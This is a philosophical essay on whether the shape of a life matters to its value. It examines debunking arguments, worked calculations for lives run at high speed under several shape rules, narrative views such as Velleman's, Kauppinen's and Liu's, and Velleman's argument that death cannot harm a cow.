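Hersch and Weltman's debunking argument does not depend on any of these experiments. In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, they argue that people judge the uphill life to be better because of three sensible desires, none of which is for an upward slope. Both Buttons get 52 units of welfare over their lives, so if these desires explain why Forwards Button seems better off, we don't need to suppose that the slope itself makes his life better.

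People want to have good things ahead of them, and for most of his life, Forwards Button has better things to look forward to than Backwards Button. But Backwards Button should accept a chance to stay at his current level instead of declining further, even though his life would still not slope upward.

Many of us would also rather have suffered something worse yesterday than suffer something less bad tomorrow. In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Ruth Lee and colleagues (2020) found that adults and children from the age of seven prefer their pain to be in the past and their pleasure in the future, and think that other people do too. Younger children preferred both to be in the past. Hersch and Weltman compare past suffering to the price of a theater ticket you have already bought. The money is gone whether you go or not, so your decision should depend only on whether you would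 enjoy the show.

The remaining desire is to have as good a life as one can get. Suppose that after two of the five stages, Backwards Button can swap the rest of his life for the rest of Forwards Button's. He has already had 20 and 15 units, and he now gets 10, 15 and 20, for a total of 80 instead of 52. If Forwards Button made the opposite swap, his total would be only 24. So at that point, anyone would want to be on the upward path from then on. But Backwards Button's new life ends at the level where it began, and it is better because it contains 28 more units.

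The explanation works best for someone in the middle of a life. Velleman's reader is comparing two complete lives, and at the end of a life no good things are ahead and no exchange can add to the total. Hersch and Weltman say that looking back from one's deathbed is just looking at life from its last moment. They also suggest that people want bad times to be as far in the past as possible, which could still make Forwards Button's life look better from that moment. But if distance from bad times makes a life better, then the order of good and bad times matters, which would be a kind of shape view even if it didn't favor steady improvement in particular.

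Hersch and Weltman argue that we can also compare the Buttons from outside any moment of their lives. Someone might tell you Button's story but not remember whether he lived it forwards or backwards. If you learn that he had good relationships and succeeded at most of what he tried, you can say with some confidence that his life was good. This is true, but it doesn't show that learning the order would never change your opinion. We can also tell that a meal was good from a list of its dishes, but someone who thinks dessert should come last will still want to know the order.

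They have a better point about why good downhill lives are hard to imagine. Babies can't write great books or have adult friendships, so a normal life that started at its highest level would have to lack many of the things we value. Backwards Button avoids this problem because he can be a celebrated actor in old age, at the start of his life, and lose interest in acting as he gets younger. He can't spend decades working towards that early success, so a life of teaching or quiet religious contemplation may be a fairer test. When I imagine two such lives, with the good years at opposite ends, my preference for the uphill life is much weaker than in Velleman's original pair.

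They also imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse on the grounds that the change would flatten the upward slope of your life. But this shows only that a large gain in welfare outweighs a small loss of slope. A person can think slope has some value and still accept the offer.

### Explaining a judgment without refuting it

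Even a complete explanation of why people prefer the uphill life would not show that they are wrong. There is presumably a psychological explanation of why people think agony is bad, but nobody concludes that it isn't. An explanation undermines a judgment when it shows that people would have made it whether or not it was true. Hersch and Weltman also argue, on grounds of simplicity, that if wants that almost everyone accepts already explain the judgment, it gives us no reason to believe in a further value of slope.

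The appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it works only if those wants explain the whole judgment. Dorsey's Nospmis may be a counterexample, since she never wanted her life to improve overall. But Dorsey says only that he is "tempted" to call her life better than Simpson's, and his argument doesn't require her life to be better overall. If the judgment is that tentative, a debunker has less to explain.

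Feldman thinks people who favor the uphill life are confused. As Hersch and Weltman report, he suggests they may be mixing up their own pleasure in contemplating a life with the pleasure of the person living it, or how good a life is for the world with how good it is for that person. Hersch and Weltman, by contrast, think the wants behind the judgment are sensible. They also allow that having better things ahead might raise a person's welfare. If it does, two lives with the same events in opposite orders could differ in total welfare, and the uphill life would be better because its total is higher.

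The end effect looks more damaging, because in the cold-water experiment we know people made a mistake. A defender of shape views could reply that those students were relying on memory, whereas Velleman's reader has both lives in front of her and doesn't need to remember how anything felt. Aldrovandi describes one memory-based explanation, that people remember the peak of an episode because it is distinctive and the end because it is recent. But the people who read the discomfort ratings didn't need to remember anything either, and they still preferred 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8. The people who rated Jen's life also worked from a description. So bad memory can't fully explain the end effect.

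A better reason to treat a life differently from a minute of cold water is that philosophers disagree about whether the order of events in a life matters in itself. Hardly anyone thinks the order of painful sensations does, so we can call the students' choice a mistake without taking a controversial position. But if we assume that adding good years always improves a life, we have already rejected views such as Fletcher's, on which a worse ending can outweigh a little more life.

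We can test the James Dean effect by supposing that Jen could choose at 30 between dying and living five more years that were slightly happy. Almost everyone would advise her to live, which suggests that the effect is a mistake, or at least a judgment people would abandon when it mattered. The uphill preference has no equally simple test, because the two lives have equal totals and neither is the other with something added. The experiments make me less confident in the uphill preference, especially when the uphill life also has the better ending, but they don't show that it is mistaken.

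### Judgments about length

Duration neglect also raises doubts about intuitions concerning very long or very short lives. If doubling the length of Jen's life makes no difference to how people rate it, their reactions to such lives are poor evidence about what length is worth. An additive theorist can use this to answer the case of Haydn and the oyster. People who choose Haydn's life may be comparing a typical day in his life with one in the oyster's, and paying little attention to the 616,000 years.

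The same doubt applies to lives that run at different speeds. Someone who thinks God's fast universe would be no worse for her than the slow one may be right that the fast life contains as much experienced time. But she may be ignoring length, and might have rated a life half as long, by any measure, just as highly. Her judgment supports the importance of experienced time only if she would have noticed that something was missing from the shorter life.

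The opposite intuition, that a life over in an instant must be bad, may also be unreliable. Kahneman and colleagues allow that duration could affect people's judgments when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and an 80-year life that takes 2.5 milliseconds is much shorter than expected. The number may alarm people even if it has no bearing on the worth of the life.

The students in the cold-water experiment usually knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people neglect duration because they don't attend to it. Cases that make people attend to length should therefore be more reliable, and the best of these put two episodes side by side and change only their length. Geoffrey Lee's choice between an hour of pain at normal brain speed and an hour at double speed does this well, so it is better evidence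 about the time measure than a general impression of how good a very fast life would be.

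## What speeding up a life does to the value of its shape

People formed their preference for lives that improve by thinking about lives that last for decades, but we can still calculate what shape views imply for a much faster life. Dorsey quotes a convenient test case from Temkin, in which two people each live for a century. One spends twenty years at each of the levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other goes through the same levels in reverse. At a speed factor of 1,000, each life lasts 36.5 days and each stage about a week.

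The philosophers who defend shape views had lives at normal speed in mind, so the calculations here are this report's own. The weights are only illustrations.

If we measure time by experience, the speed-up doesn't change the value of either life. Each stage still lasts twenty years and begins at the same age. But a shape view can depend on time in two ways, through how long a good period lasts and how late it comes. Someone who measured length by experience and lateness by the clock would value the fast lives at about 5,003 and 5,002, because all their good times would come within weeks of birth.

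### Three rules for counting shape

Measured by clock time, the plain sum of welfare falls from 5,000 to 5 for both lives. The effect on the value of their shape depends on how a view counts that value.

On Glasgow's view, gains and losses in welfare count toward a life's value. Suppose each level gained adds as much as one unit of welfare for one year, and each level lost subtracts the same amount. The rising life gains 80 levels, which adds 80 units to its sum, and the falling life loses 80 levels, which subtracts 80 units.

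A view on which later goods count for more could instead weight each moment by how much of the life is complete. If t is the person's age and T is the length of her whole life, the weight is

1 + t/T

which goes from 1 at birth to 2 at death. The average weights in the five stages are 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, so the rising life is worth 20 × (11 + 39 + 75 + 119 + 171), or 8,300, and the falling life is worth 6,700.

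Or the weight could depend on age in clock years:

1 + t/100

This gives the same results for a life of exactly a hundred years. But someone who dies at five weeks old never gets a weight above 1.001.

| Rule | Rising life, normal speed | Falling life, normal speed | Rising life, 1,000 times faster | Falling life, 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Gains and losses | 5,080 | 4,920 | 85 | −75 |
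| Weight by fraction of life completed | 8,300 | 6,700 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Weight by age in clock years | 8,300 | 6,700 | 5.003 | 5.002 |

Speeding up a life by a factor of s divides the length of every stage, and therefore the plain sum, by s. Gains and losses keep their full value because they depend only on the levels a person passes through, which don't change. Weights based on the fraction of life completed also stay the same at each stage, but they apply to shorter stages, so the value of shape is divided by s, like the plain sum. With weights based on clock age, each stage is both shorter and earlier, so the gap between the two lives is divided by s². When s is 1,000, the gap falls from 1,600 units to 0.0016.

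The rising life stays ahead under all three shape rules, but how much better the falling life would have to be to catch up depends on the rule and often on the speed. If we weight by fraction of life completed, every moment of the falling life would have to be about 24% better, at any speed. If we weight by clock age, it would have to be 24% better at normal speed but only 0.03% better at a thousand times that speed. Under the gains-and-losses rule, 3.3% is enough at normal speed, but no proportional improvement would help in the fast life, because it would also make the fall bigger.

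The result of −75 is the strangest in the table, because the falling life never goes below level 10 yet comes out worse than no life at all. This happens at any speed factor above 62.5. At 62.5, the life lasts about nineteen months and its plain sum is exactly 80.

Kamm objects to decline partly because it lowers a person's average welfare to date, and this reason can lead to the same problem. The falling person's average drops from 90 to 50 whatever the speed of her life. If each level of that drop subtracts one unit of value, her fast life is worth 5 − 40, or −35. Kamm doesn't say how much to subtract, and she could avoid this result by making the amount depend on how long the average takes to fall.

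### Measuring lateness

Slote says that some goods count for more because they come late, but "late" could mean late in the life or many years after birth. His idea about the prime of life is clearer, because the prime is a stage of biological development. In a compressed life the body and mind develop faster too, so the prime comes at the same relative point in the life.

Suppose the prime of life runs from age 20 to 60 and counts double. The rising life is then worth 6,600 and the falling life 7,400, because the falling person is doing better during those years. At a thousand times the speed, these values become 6.6 and 7.4. If Slote had defined the prime by calendar age, neither fast person would reach it, and both lives would be worth 5.

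Weighting by fraction of life completed handles speed well, but it can make a life worth less when good years are added to the end. Suppose a woman lives fifty years at level 10 and then dies. With weights that rise steadily from 1 to 2 over her life, her life is worth 750. If she instead lives another ten years at level 1, which are still good years, the value falls to about 728, because her first fifty years are now only the first five-sixths of her life and get lower weights.

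Weights based on age avoid this, because adding years to a life doesn't change the age at which anything in it happened. We can also measure age in *experienced* years. If the weight is 1 + t/100, where t is age in experienced years, the fast lives are worth 8.3 and 6.7, even if we still measure the length of each stage by the clock. Someone who believes that later goods count for more therefore has a good reason to measure lateness by experience, however she measures length.

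### When the ending fills the life

To apply Fletcher's view, suppose the last ten hours add as much to a life as one extra year at the same level would. At normal speed, the rising life is worth 5,090 and the falling life 5,010.

Ten hours is 1/87,600 of a century. If the ending always takes up that fraction of a life, it lasts 36 seconds in the fast lives, which are then worth 5.09 and 5.01. If the ending always lasts ten hours by the clock, it keeps its full value, so the fast lives are worth 95 and 15, and almost all the value of the rising life comes from its ending.

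This changes again above a speed factor of 17,520, where a whole stage takes less than ten hours and the ending begins to include earlier stages. At 87,600 the whole life takes ten hours, so every moment belongs to the ending and gets the same extra weight. The order then no longer matters, and both lives are worth about 50, even though the view was supposed to explain why the rising life is better.

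Fletcher doesn't discuss fast lives, but several things he says count against defining the end of a life as a fixed period of clock time. He thinks we already have an ordinary idea of the end of someone's life, and that it can't include forty years. At a speed factor of 35,040, ten clock hours contain forty years of experience, so on his view the last ten clock hours of such a life would be too long to count as its end.

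He also thinks that what matters is the end of *conscious* life. He compares someone who dies in terrible pain with someone who has the same pain, then lies unconscious for a while before dying. Other things being equal, he sees no reason to choose one death over the other. So he ignores clock time that passes without experience, although this doesn't settle how to measure the time during which someone is conscious.

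His comparison with novels supports the same conclusion. A fast reader finishes the last chapter in less time, but it still covers only the end of the book.

A fixed fraction is a problem for very short lives, and Fletcher wants his view to apply to children who live for only a few days. One part in 87,600 of a three-day life is about three seconds, which seems too short to be the end of anyone's life. Ten *experienced* hours works better in both cases, giving the child an ending of ten hours and the compressed life an ending of 36 seconds of clock time. Fletcher could object that ten hours is too much of a three-day life, but he could then choose a shorter period of experienced time.

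### Accepting that a good life can be worse than nothing

Defenders of gains and losses could accept the result of −75. They already think a life can be worse than the sum of its moments, and they might say that a steep fall can do more harm than five weeks of good experience can make up for.

But this would also affect what they should want for the person living the life. At a thousand times normal speed, her first stage, at level 90, lasts about a week and is worth 1.8 units. The drop to level 70 then subtracts 20 units, and the stage that follows adds only 1.4. So it would be better for her to die before the drop, even though she would miss decades of experience at level 70 and below. Above a speed factor of only 10, her last stage is not worth living, even though she is at level 10 throughout it.

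The rule is even harder to accept when the fast life is bad. Someone who rises through levels −90, −70, −50, −30 and −10 is badly off from birth to death. At normal speed her life is worth −4,920. At a thousand times that speed, the plain sum is −5 and the gain is still 80, so her life is worth 75. If the rule were right, we could make a life that is bad throughout worth living by running it faster.

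Giving gains and losses less weight only raises the speed at which these problems begin. If each level gained or lost is worth p units instead of one, the value of the falling life becomes negative at a speed factor of 62.5/p. If p is 0.01, that factor is 6,250, and a century of life at that speed still lasts almost six days.

### Making gains and losses depend on duration

Glasgow considers a version of this problem, though not for fast lives. He thinks even very small or very brief gains and losses affect how good an episode is, but the effect can be too tiny to notice. He adds that anyone who doubts this could limit his account to larger or longer changes.

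The falling person's losses are brief by the clock, but she still loses 80 levels, so their effect in the simple formula is not tiny. If brief losses are supposed to matter little, the formula needs a rule that reduces their value, and it has none.

Ignoring brief losses altogether makes a life's value jump at the cutoff. Suppose a decline counts only if it lasts at least one clock year, and the falling person's decline lasts her whole life. At a speed factor of 100, her life lasts exactly a year and is worth 50 − 80, or −30. At 101, her life is just too short for the decline to count, so its value jumps to about 49.5. Such a small increase in speed can't make her life that much better.

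Glasgow also says a slope depends on both the size of the gap between two levels and how quickly it closes. If faster falls are worse, speeding up a life makes its losses count for more. Suppose the falling person's welfare drops smoothly from 90 to 10, at 0.8 levels a year, and we multiply the size of the drop by its speed. The deduction for the fall is 64 units at normal speed, but 64,000 in the fast life. The life's total value would then become negative at a speed factor of about 9 instead of 62.5. Glasgow doesn't say the deduction grows this way, but a defender who wants speed to matter has to explain why it shouldn't.

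Another option is to make the adjustment for each gain or loss proportional to the length of the life. The fast lives are then worth 5.08 and 4.92, a thousandth of their values at normal speed. But a past loss then counts for more the longer the person lives. Suppose a man's welfare fell by 50 levels in middle age and has stayed at 0.4 since. Another year adds 0.4 units to his sum but raises the deduction for the fall by 0.5, so a mildly good year makes his life worse. The plain sum already counts the low level in each year after the fall, which weakens the defence that a loss is worse if someone has to live with it for longer.

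Glasgow's suggestion that a slope always matters less than the difference in momentary value between its two ends doesn't help much either. Here that difference is 80 levels, and we can't subtract levels from a lifetime total until we say how long they last. If a moment counts as a year, the limit is 80 units and the fast life can still be worth almost −75. If it counts as a second, the limit is about 0.0000025 units, which keeps the fast life's value positive but also makes shape worth practically nothing in a life of a hundred years.

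All these problems come from converting a change in level into an amount of welfare. The illustration did this by treating each level as if it lasted a clock year, which is ten times as long as the whole compressed life. An experienced year takes less than nine hours at that speed. Using an experienced year for the conversion gives 5.08 and 4.92 without making past losses depend on how long the person goes on living. But someone who does this while adding up the rest of the life's welfare by clock time needs a reason for using experienced time only for changes in level.

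### Adopting experienced time, or rejecting the value of slope

The simplest way to avoid a negative result for the fast life is to measure everything by experienced time. The falling life is then worth 4,920 at any speed, and the miserable rising life stays at −4,920. Defenders of gains and losses have a stronger reason to reject clock time than additive theorists do, because on an additive view clock time makes a fast life count for less but never turns a good life into a bad one.

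Using experienced time doesn't fix the formula's problem with lives that are cut short. Suppose a baby lives for one year at normal speed, while her welfare falls steadily from level 20 to level 5. Her moments add up to 12.5 units and the formula subtracts 15 for the decline, so her life is worth −2.5 by either measure of time. Many people will agree with Fletcher that even a very short life goes better if it improves, but it doesn't follow that a baby who was well off every day of her life would have been better off not living.

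Ordinary days can also be a problem for the formula if losses count for more than gains. Suppose losing a level subtracts 1.1 units and regaining it adds 1. A woman at level 10 whose welfare briefly dips by one level each day loses 0.1 units a day, or 36.5 a year, so her year is worth about 10 − 36.5 = −26.5. Limiting the formula to longer or larger changes would fix this example, but we would again have to say where the limit is and why crossing it matters so much.

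Hersch and Weltman avoid all these results by denying that slope has any value of its own. None of the three sensible desires they describe in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* requires a penalty for each level lost. They suggest that we want bad times to be far behind us because time heals. In the fast rising life, the worst stage is never more than about a month in the past. But healing speeds up with everything else, so by the end the person living it has had eighty experienced years to recover.

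They reject only the idea that an upward slope makes a life better, and they say that refuting every other view on which shape matters would take further arguments. The fast lives support their argument against assigning a fixed value to gains and losses, especially since the baby's case doesn't depend on which measure of time we choose. The fast lives give no reason to reject extra weight for later goods or for endings, as long as we measure lateness and the length of an ending by experience. They also don't undermine Dorsey's view that improvement is only a sign of valuable relations between events, since he doesn't count the fall itself as bad.

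## Narrative views and who can have a life story

A welfare profile does not show the relations between events that Dorsey has in mind. Velleman illustrates this in *Well-Being and Time* with one of Slote's politicians, who spends years out of power before winning high office. Suppose the man had instead won the lottery and gone on a cruise around the world, and had been just as well off at every moment. Velleman thinks the election would still add more to the value of his life, because it is a reward he earned and makes his years of struggle a good investment, while the lottery would make them superfluous.

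The two versions of the man's life have the same welfare profile, so anyone who judges lives only by their profiles has to rank them equally. This includes additive theorists and also Slote and Glasgow, who disagree with them only about what to calculate from the profile. On a narrative view, we also need to know what the person was trying to do and what caused what.

### How later events change earlier ones

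Velleman uses "meaning" for an event's role in the story of a life. A politician's election victory may end years of frustration or come just before his downfall, and nobody can tell which on election night. What happens later can therefore change how much the victory adds to his life, but not how well off he was that night. Velleman thinks it would be strange to tell someone who had a miserable childhood that it wasn't so bad after all because her hopes came true at forty.

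Velleman also gives the example of a marriage that is unhappy for its first ten years. In one version, you then divorce and are happy with someone else. In the other, the marriage recovers and you come to see the bad years as the foundation of your happiness. You are equally well off from day to day in both, but he thinks your life goes better if the marriage recovers, because the bad years were then not wasted.

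A desire theorist could say that the divorce frustrates an extra wish, to make the original marriage work. Velleman answers by adding an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, which you never acted on during the ten years. Each version of your life now fulfills one old wish and frustrates another, but he still prefers the one in which your efforts paid off. Peter Railton suggested to him that this just brings in a further wish, for one's efforts to be rewarded. Velleman replies that we want our efforts to be rewarded even in an imagined life in which we would not have that wish. His reply is fair, but people who regard ten years of effort as a sunk cost may not share his preference.

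Velleman finds the same pattern in the common belief that we should learn from our misfortunes. If lifetime welfare is a sum, a lesson from a tragedy is worth no more than an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia. Someone urged to learn from her loss could then sensibly answer, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." Velleman thinks this answer misses the point of learning from a loss, which is to keep it from being a total loss. Usefulness alone doesn't add value to the loss, since otherwise we would have reason to pursue all our goals by the most roundabout route. But he says that learning from a misfortune can redeem it, while reading the encyclopedia can only offset it, because a useful loss has a place in the person's progress through life.

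An additive theorist might say that lessons from our own mistakes are more useful because we are likely to repeat those mistakes. Velleman points out that we also value learning from freak accidents and grave illnesses, which need not involve any mistake, and from mistakes we can never repeat. Another additive explanation, that people who learn from an illness simply cope better with the rest of their lives, is harder to rule out. The example assumes that they do not, but readers may find that assumption hard to keep in mind.

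### Two arguments against adding

Velleman concludes from these cases that we can't calculate the value of a life from amounts of momentary welfare, even if we know their order and can weight them however we like. He compares this with justice in a society. If justice means the right proportions between people's shares, we can recognize it from the size of the shares, but if it means that people get what they deserve, we also need to know what they did. Velleman thinks that judging a life likewise requires information beyond the amounts of welfare in it.

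Velleman's view goes further than rejecting separability, because it implies that two lives with the same list of welfare levels may not be equally good. Debreu's theorem is about how to rank such lists, and even someone whose ranking isn't separable can agree that two lives with the same list are equally good.

Velleman also thinks some bad turns in a life story may be impossible to make up for. On Slote's view, enough happiness in childhood could always outweigh a disastrous middle age, even if childhood counts for less. Velleman doubts this, and sees some wisdom in the Athenian statesman Solon, who refused to call King Croesus happy before knowing how his life would turn out. He thinks a patient could reasonably turn down a few more good weeks if dying sooner would give her story a better ending.

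But even if welfare profiles leave something out, it does not follow that there are losses no amount of other good can make up for. Learning from a misfortune could have a value that no profile shows and still be worth, say, two good years. Velleman's main evidence that such losses exist is how we react to biographies and stories like that of Croesus.

Velleman also argues that when we judge how well off someone is at a moment, we consider only the facts of that moment and ignore how its events bear on earlier and later ones. The levels we assign to two moments therefore may not add up to the value of both together. Multiplying the frequencies of two traits can go wrong for a similar reason. If one person in fifty has red hair and one in fifty has a hot temper, multiplying implies that one in 2,500 has both. That is right if the traits are independent, but if they always occur together, the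 figure is one in fifty. We make the same kind of mistake if we judge someone's finances and health separately and add the results, because a million dollars may benefit a gravely ill person much less than a healthy one.

This explains how adding could go wrong, but it doesn't show that it does. Multiplying gives the right answer if two traits are independent, and adding gives the right answer if the value of one moment never depends on another. Velleman still needs the politician and the marriage as evidence that the value of one moment can depend on another.

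He also denies that judgments about moments are rough approximations to the truth about the whole life. People live from moment to moment and also as the protagonists of whole lives. He thinks they have real interests in both roles, and that no general rule puts their interest in the whole life first.

### Projects and progress

Velleman says little about which stories are good for the people living them. Dorsey suggests that the important relations are those that tie events into long-term projects. If someone wants to be a world-class tennis player, taking up the game, practicing and winning tournaments all belong to one achievement. Dorsey leaves room for other accounts, including ones on which a project's length adds nothing to its value. On his view, as in his comparison of McKeon and Riggins, the timing of a success doesn't matter in itself, so the view is compatible with temporal neutrality.

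Dorsey supports his view by comparing two weekends. On the Lost Weekend, he enjoys a football game on Friday night but drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. On the Found Weekend, he drinks too much on Thursday, feels terrible on Friday, is slightly better on Saturday and enjoys a game on Sunday. If improvement is good in itself, the Found Weekend should be better. Glasgow accepts this, but Dorsey sees no difference worth caring about, since neither hangover affects his long-term projects.

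Someone could object that a hangover and a recovery also make a story. Dorsey replies that we can use our judgments about cases to tell which stories have value, and that this one has none. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the weekends example stronger evidence against rival views than for any particular account of good stories.

Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, gives a more detailed account. He argues that stories are about planning agents, meaning beings who adopt goals, take steps towards them and run into obstacles. A list of the day's meetings is not a story, and neither is a recipe. What matters for welfare is how the events in someone's life actually bear on her goals, whether or not anyone ever tells the story. He expresses the narrative value of an event as a product:

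NV = I × V × D

Here I is how much the event helps or hinders the person's goals, V is how valuable those goals are, and D is how much she deserves success for using her abilities well. Kauppinen says there is no precise way to measure these factors, but invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose rain saves the rice crops of two neighbors, one who worked day and night and one who hardly bothered. If I is 2 and V is 10 for both, and D is 0.9 for the hard worker and 0.1 for her neighbor, the rain is worth 18 to the hard worker and 2 to her neighbor. If a drought had ruined both crops instead, with I at −2, the hard worker would have lost 18 and her neighbor 2.

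The formula fits Velleman's cases well. The politician's lottery win does not advance his political goals. The painful arguments help bring about later happiness in the marriage that recovers, but produce no later good in the one that ends. Kauppinen adds up the narrative values of events to get the narrative value of a life, so he has to let later events change the value of earlier moments.

Kauppinen's most striking example is Martin Luther Bling, whose life is the same as Martin Luther King's until 1966. Bling then sells his name to advertisers and opens a civil rights theme park with segregated facilities, which seriously damages what the movement had achieved. He is fairly happy until he dies in 1969, and Kauppinen supposes that Bling's last three years go somewhat better for him than King's troubled last years went for King. Kauppinen still thinks Bling's life is worse for Bling, because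 he ruined his own greatest success. Many people will agree that Bling's life is worse, but they may be thinking of the harm to the movement. Kauppinen needs them to judge that it is worse for Bling himself, and these judgments are hard to separate when someone has behaved so badly.

Elizabeth Harman suggested a case to Kauppinen that avoids that difficulty. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and his fear turns to joy. Another lives through the opposite change. Neither man caused the change, but the first man's life still seems better. Kauppinen answers that people who identify with a group may share in its successes and failures, though he calls this speculative. His answer would not cover a man who never felt part of a community and simply became safer as he got older. If that man's life still seems better than its reverse, then either improvement matters apart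 from any story, or we are making one of the mistakes that critics of the uphill preference describe.

### What it takes to redeem a bad time

Velleman doesn't settle what it takes to redeem a misfortune. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that it isn't enough for the bad event to cause a good one. In one of her examples, a songwriter, Ayumi, leaves her family and friends and moves to Los Angeles to pursue music. She struggles for years and works part-time in a coffee shop, where she meets Sergio. They become happy together because they both like outdoor activities. She wouldn't have met him without her sacrifice for music, but the relationship doesn't redeem that sacrifice.

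Liu thinks something has to connect what was bad about the earlier event with what is good about the later one. It might be a skill that Ayumi had to make a sacrifice to acquire, or a lesson about the cause of a failure. In another example, a man called Ding realizes that his passive-aggressive way of handling conflict ruined his marriage. He becomes more open-minded, which helps him at work, and he eventually runs a successful company. Ding's success redeems his failed marriage because he could not have achieved it without the lesson he learned.

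On Liu's account, redemption reduces the weight of a bad event in the lifetime total. She gives the example of Ben, a recovering alcoholic with a new law degree, whose drinking years count as −50. A job at a prestigious law firm would be worth 50 to him, and a job at a charity that helps young people with addictions would be worth 30. His total at the firm would be 0. If the charity job fully redeems his drinking years, their weight falls to zero and his total is 30, so he should choose the charity.

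Liu prefers this to adding a bonus for redemption, because a bonus would give people a reason to cause themselves misfortunes in order to redeem them. With her method, causing a misfortune on purpose and then fully redeeming it leaves the total unchanged.

She also says that Ben's drinking years remain just as bad for him at the time, since only their weight in the whole life changes. This partly answers Ian Dunkle's objection that talk of redemption downplays the hardship in people's lives. But full redemption is still hard to believe in, because it implies that a life with ten wretched years can be just as good as one in which those years were neutral. Velleman's view has the same problem, because he thinks redemption entirely cancels the harm of a misfortune. Liu calls that unnecessarily strong and treats complete redemption as a special case.

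### People who do not live their lives as stories

Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, denies both that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. He calls people Diachronic if they feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people have little or no such feeling, and he counts himself among them. He can remember falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, without any sense that it happened to the self who is remembering it. Episodic people can still have good memories. Strawson cites the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory but said he always felt he was just beginning.

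Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's argument limits the narrative account of personal identity without offering a valid alternative. Even if that is right, the reply concerns what makes people who they are, not how well their lives go. Kauppinen's view answers Strawson more directly on welfare: what matters is how events actually bear on a person's goals, so someone's life can go well even if she never thinks of it as a story. An Episodic musician whose years of practice lead to a great performance has used those years well, even if she feels no connection with the person who did the practicing.

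Strawson believes it is literally true that the self he is now was not there in the remote past. He doesn't apply this to lifetime welfare, but if he is right, his present self had no struggles thirty years ago for today's success to redeem. Additive theorists face the same difficulty, since they add together the welfare of those years as if it all went to one subject. Narrative and additive theorists can both reply that lifetime welfare belongs to the whole human being, and Strawson agrees that as a human being he has a past.

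### A life story at high speed

None of these philosophers discusses lives that run faster than normal, but it is fairly clear how their views apply. A uniform speed-up doesn't change the order of events. If the politician's years of struggle led to his victory at normal speed, they also lead to it in the compressed life, and he has done just as much to deserve it. So the narrative value of his life appears to stay the same whether we measure time by the clock or by experience.

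This assumes that everything in the story speeds up together. If the politician lived 80 years in a day while the voters kept their normal pace, he would die before most of them had heard of him. It also assumes that the meaning of an event doesn't depend on how long it takes by the clock. At the same speed, the couple still live through ten years of quarrels and reconciliations in the bad decade of their marriage, which is what made their perseverance impressive at normal speed. This is a reply to a possible objection, that the decade takes only about three hours by the clock and nobody can show real perseverance in that time.

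A less obvious assumption is that earlier events really cause later ones. In the case of Mogensen's Simone, if a computer works out each state of her copy's brain from the state before, the copy's efforts help bring about her later thoughts and decisions. If the computer only plays back a recording, the recording produces both the effort and the apparent success, so the effort achieves nothing. The copy may also have no real husband or voters to win over. Kauppinen thinks that when people live in a pleasant illusion, it makes no difference whether their experiences get better or worse over time. But any narrative value that a replay lacks is missing at normal speed too, so these cases don't show that speed destroys narrative value.

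Someone who adds narrative value to a sum of momentary welfare, as Kauppinen suggests we might, still has to be careful about how time is measured. Suppose the woman whose momentary welfare adds up to 400 units over 80 years fails in all her projects, which gives her story a value of −20. At normal speed her life is worth 380. If she lives it in a day and we measure by the clock, her moments add up to about 0.014 units while her story still counts for −20, so her life has negative value even though she was well off throughout. Glasgow's gains and losses led to the same result, and measuring time by experience avoids it in both cases.

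Velleman avoids the negative total because he doesn't put a person's momentary interests and her interest in a good life on a single scale. Liu's account avoids it because measuring by the clock shrinks the value of redemption along with everything else in a life. If Ben's life runs a thousand times faster, his drinking years count as −0.05 by the clock, the law firm as 0.05 and the charity as 0.03. Redeeming his past now adds 0.05 units instead of 50, but that is just as much relative to the rest of his life, so he should still choose the charity.

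### Velleman's cow

Velleman extends his argument about separate contexts to animals. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it can care about how it is doing now but not about how its good and bad moments fit together. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks even the capacity to care about it. On his view, then, no sequence of moments is better for the cow than any other, and its moments do not add up to a value for its life as a whole, "not even to zero". He concludes that death can't harm a cow, because a dead cow is not badly off at any moment and has no lifetime total that death could lower.

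One could relax Velleman's principle and say that a combination of goods is good for the cow if the cow can care about each of them separately. Velleman replies that we would then need a rule for combining them. Even counting two equally good moments as twice as good for the cow as one requires a new judgment about what is good for it, and he thinks nothing in the cow's point of view supports that judgment over any other.

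This is hard to reconcile with an earlier footnote in the same essay, where Velleman imagines a person who remains semiconscious and inactive from birth to death. Such a life has almost no story, and he says the amount of momentary welfare in it would determine its value. If a life without a story is worth the sum of its moments, it is unclear why the same isn't true of the cow's life.

Velleman's best answer is probably that the person has the capacity to care about her whole life, even though she never uses it. He requires only that a subject could care about something under some conditions, and she might have cared about her whole life if she had woken up. A cow could do so only if we changed it so much that it was no longer a cow. But this doesn't explain why the person's moments should simply add up. She has never had a preference about how to combine them, and Velleman's objection to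 adding up a cow's moments was that nothing in the cow's perspective favors one rule for combining them over another. So the footnote and the cow argument are consistent only if an unused capacity is enough to favor adding over every other rule, and he doesn't argue for that.

Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, defends the ordinary view. Cows feel pleasure and pain, and if pleasure is good for them, more of it makes their lives go better, other things equal. Death sometimes deprives a cow of a future with more pleasure than pain, and is then bad for it. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, similarly argue that slaughter harms animals by depriving them of future good experiences. On Oxford University Press's blog, a critic of meat-eating says that even free-range animals who die painlessly in their sleep would have been better off living longer. Velleman would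 say that all of them assume that an animal's good moments accumulate, which he denies.

Bradley also rejects the idea that something can be bad for an individual only if she can understand why. He is replying to Ruth Cigman, who thinks death is bad only for those who grasp what a radical change it is, and he points out that on her view death would not be bad for an infant. The example is awkward for Velleman too, since babies presumably don't think of themselves as lasting through time. Velleman could reply that a baby would come to care about its life if it grew up. But then whether a creature's pleasures add up now would depend on whether it could naturally develop that capacity, and it isn't obvious why it should.

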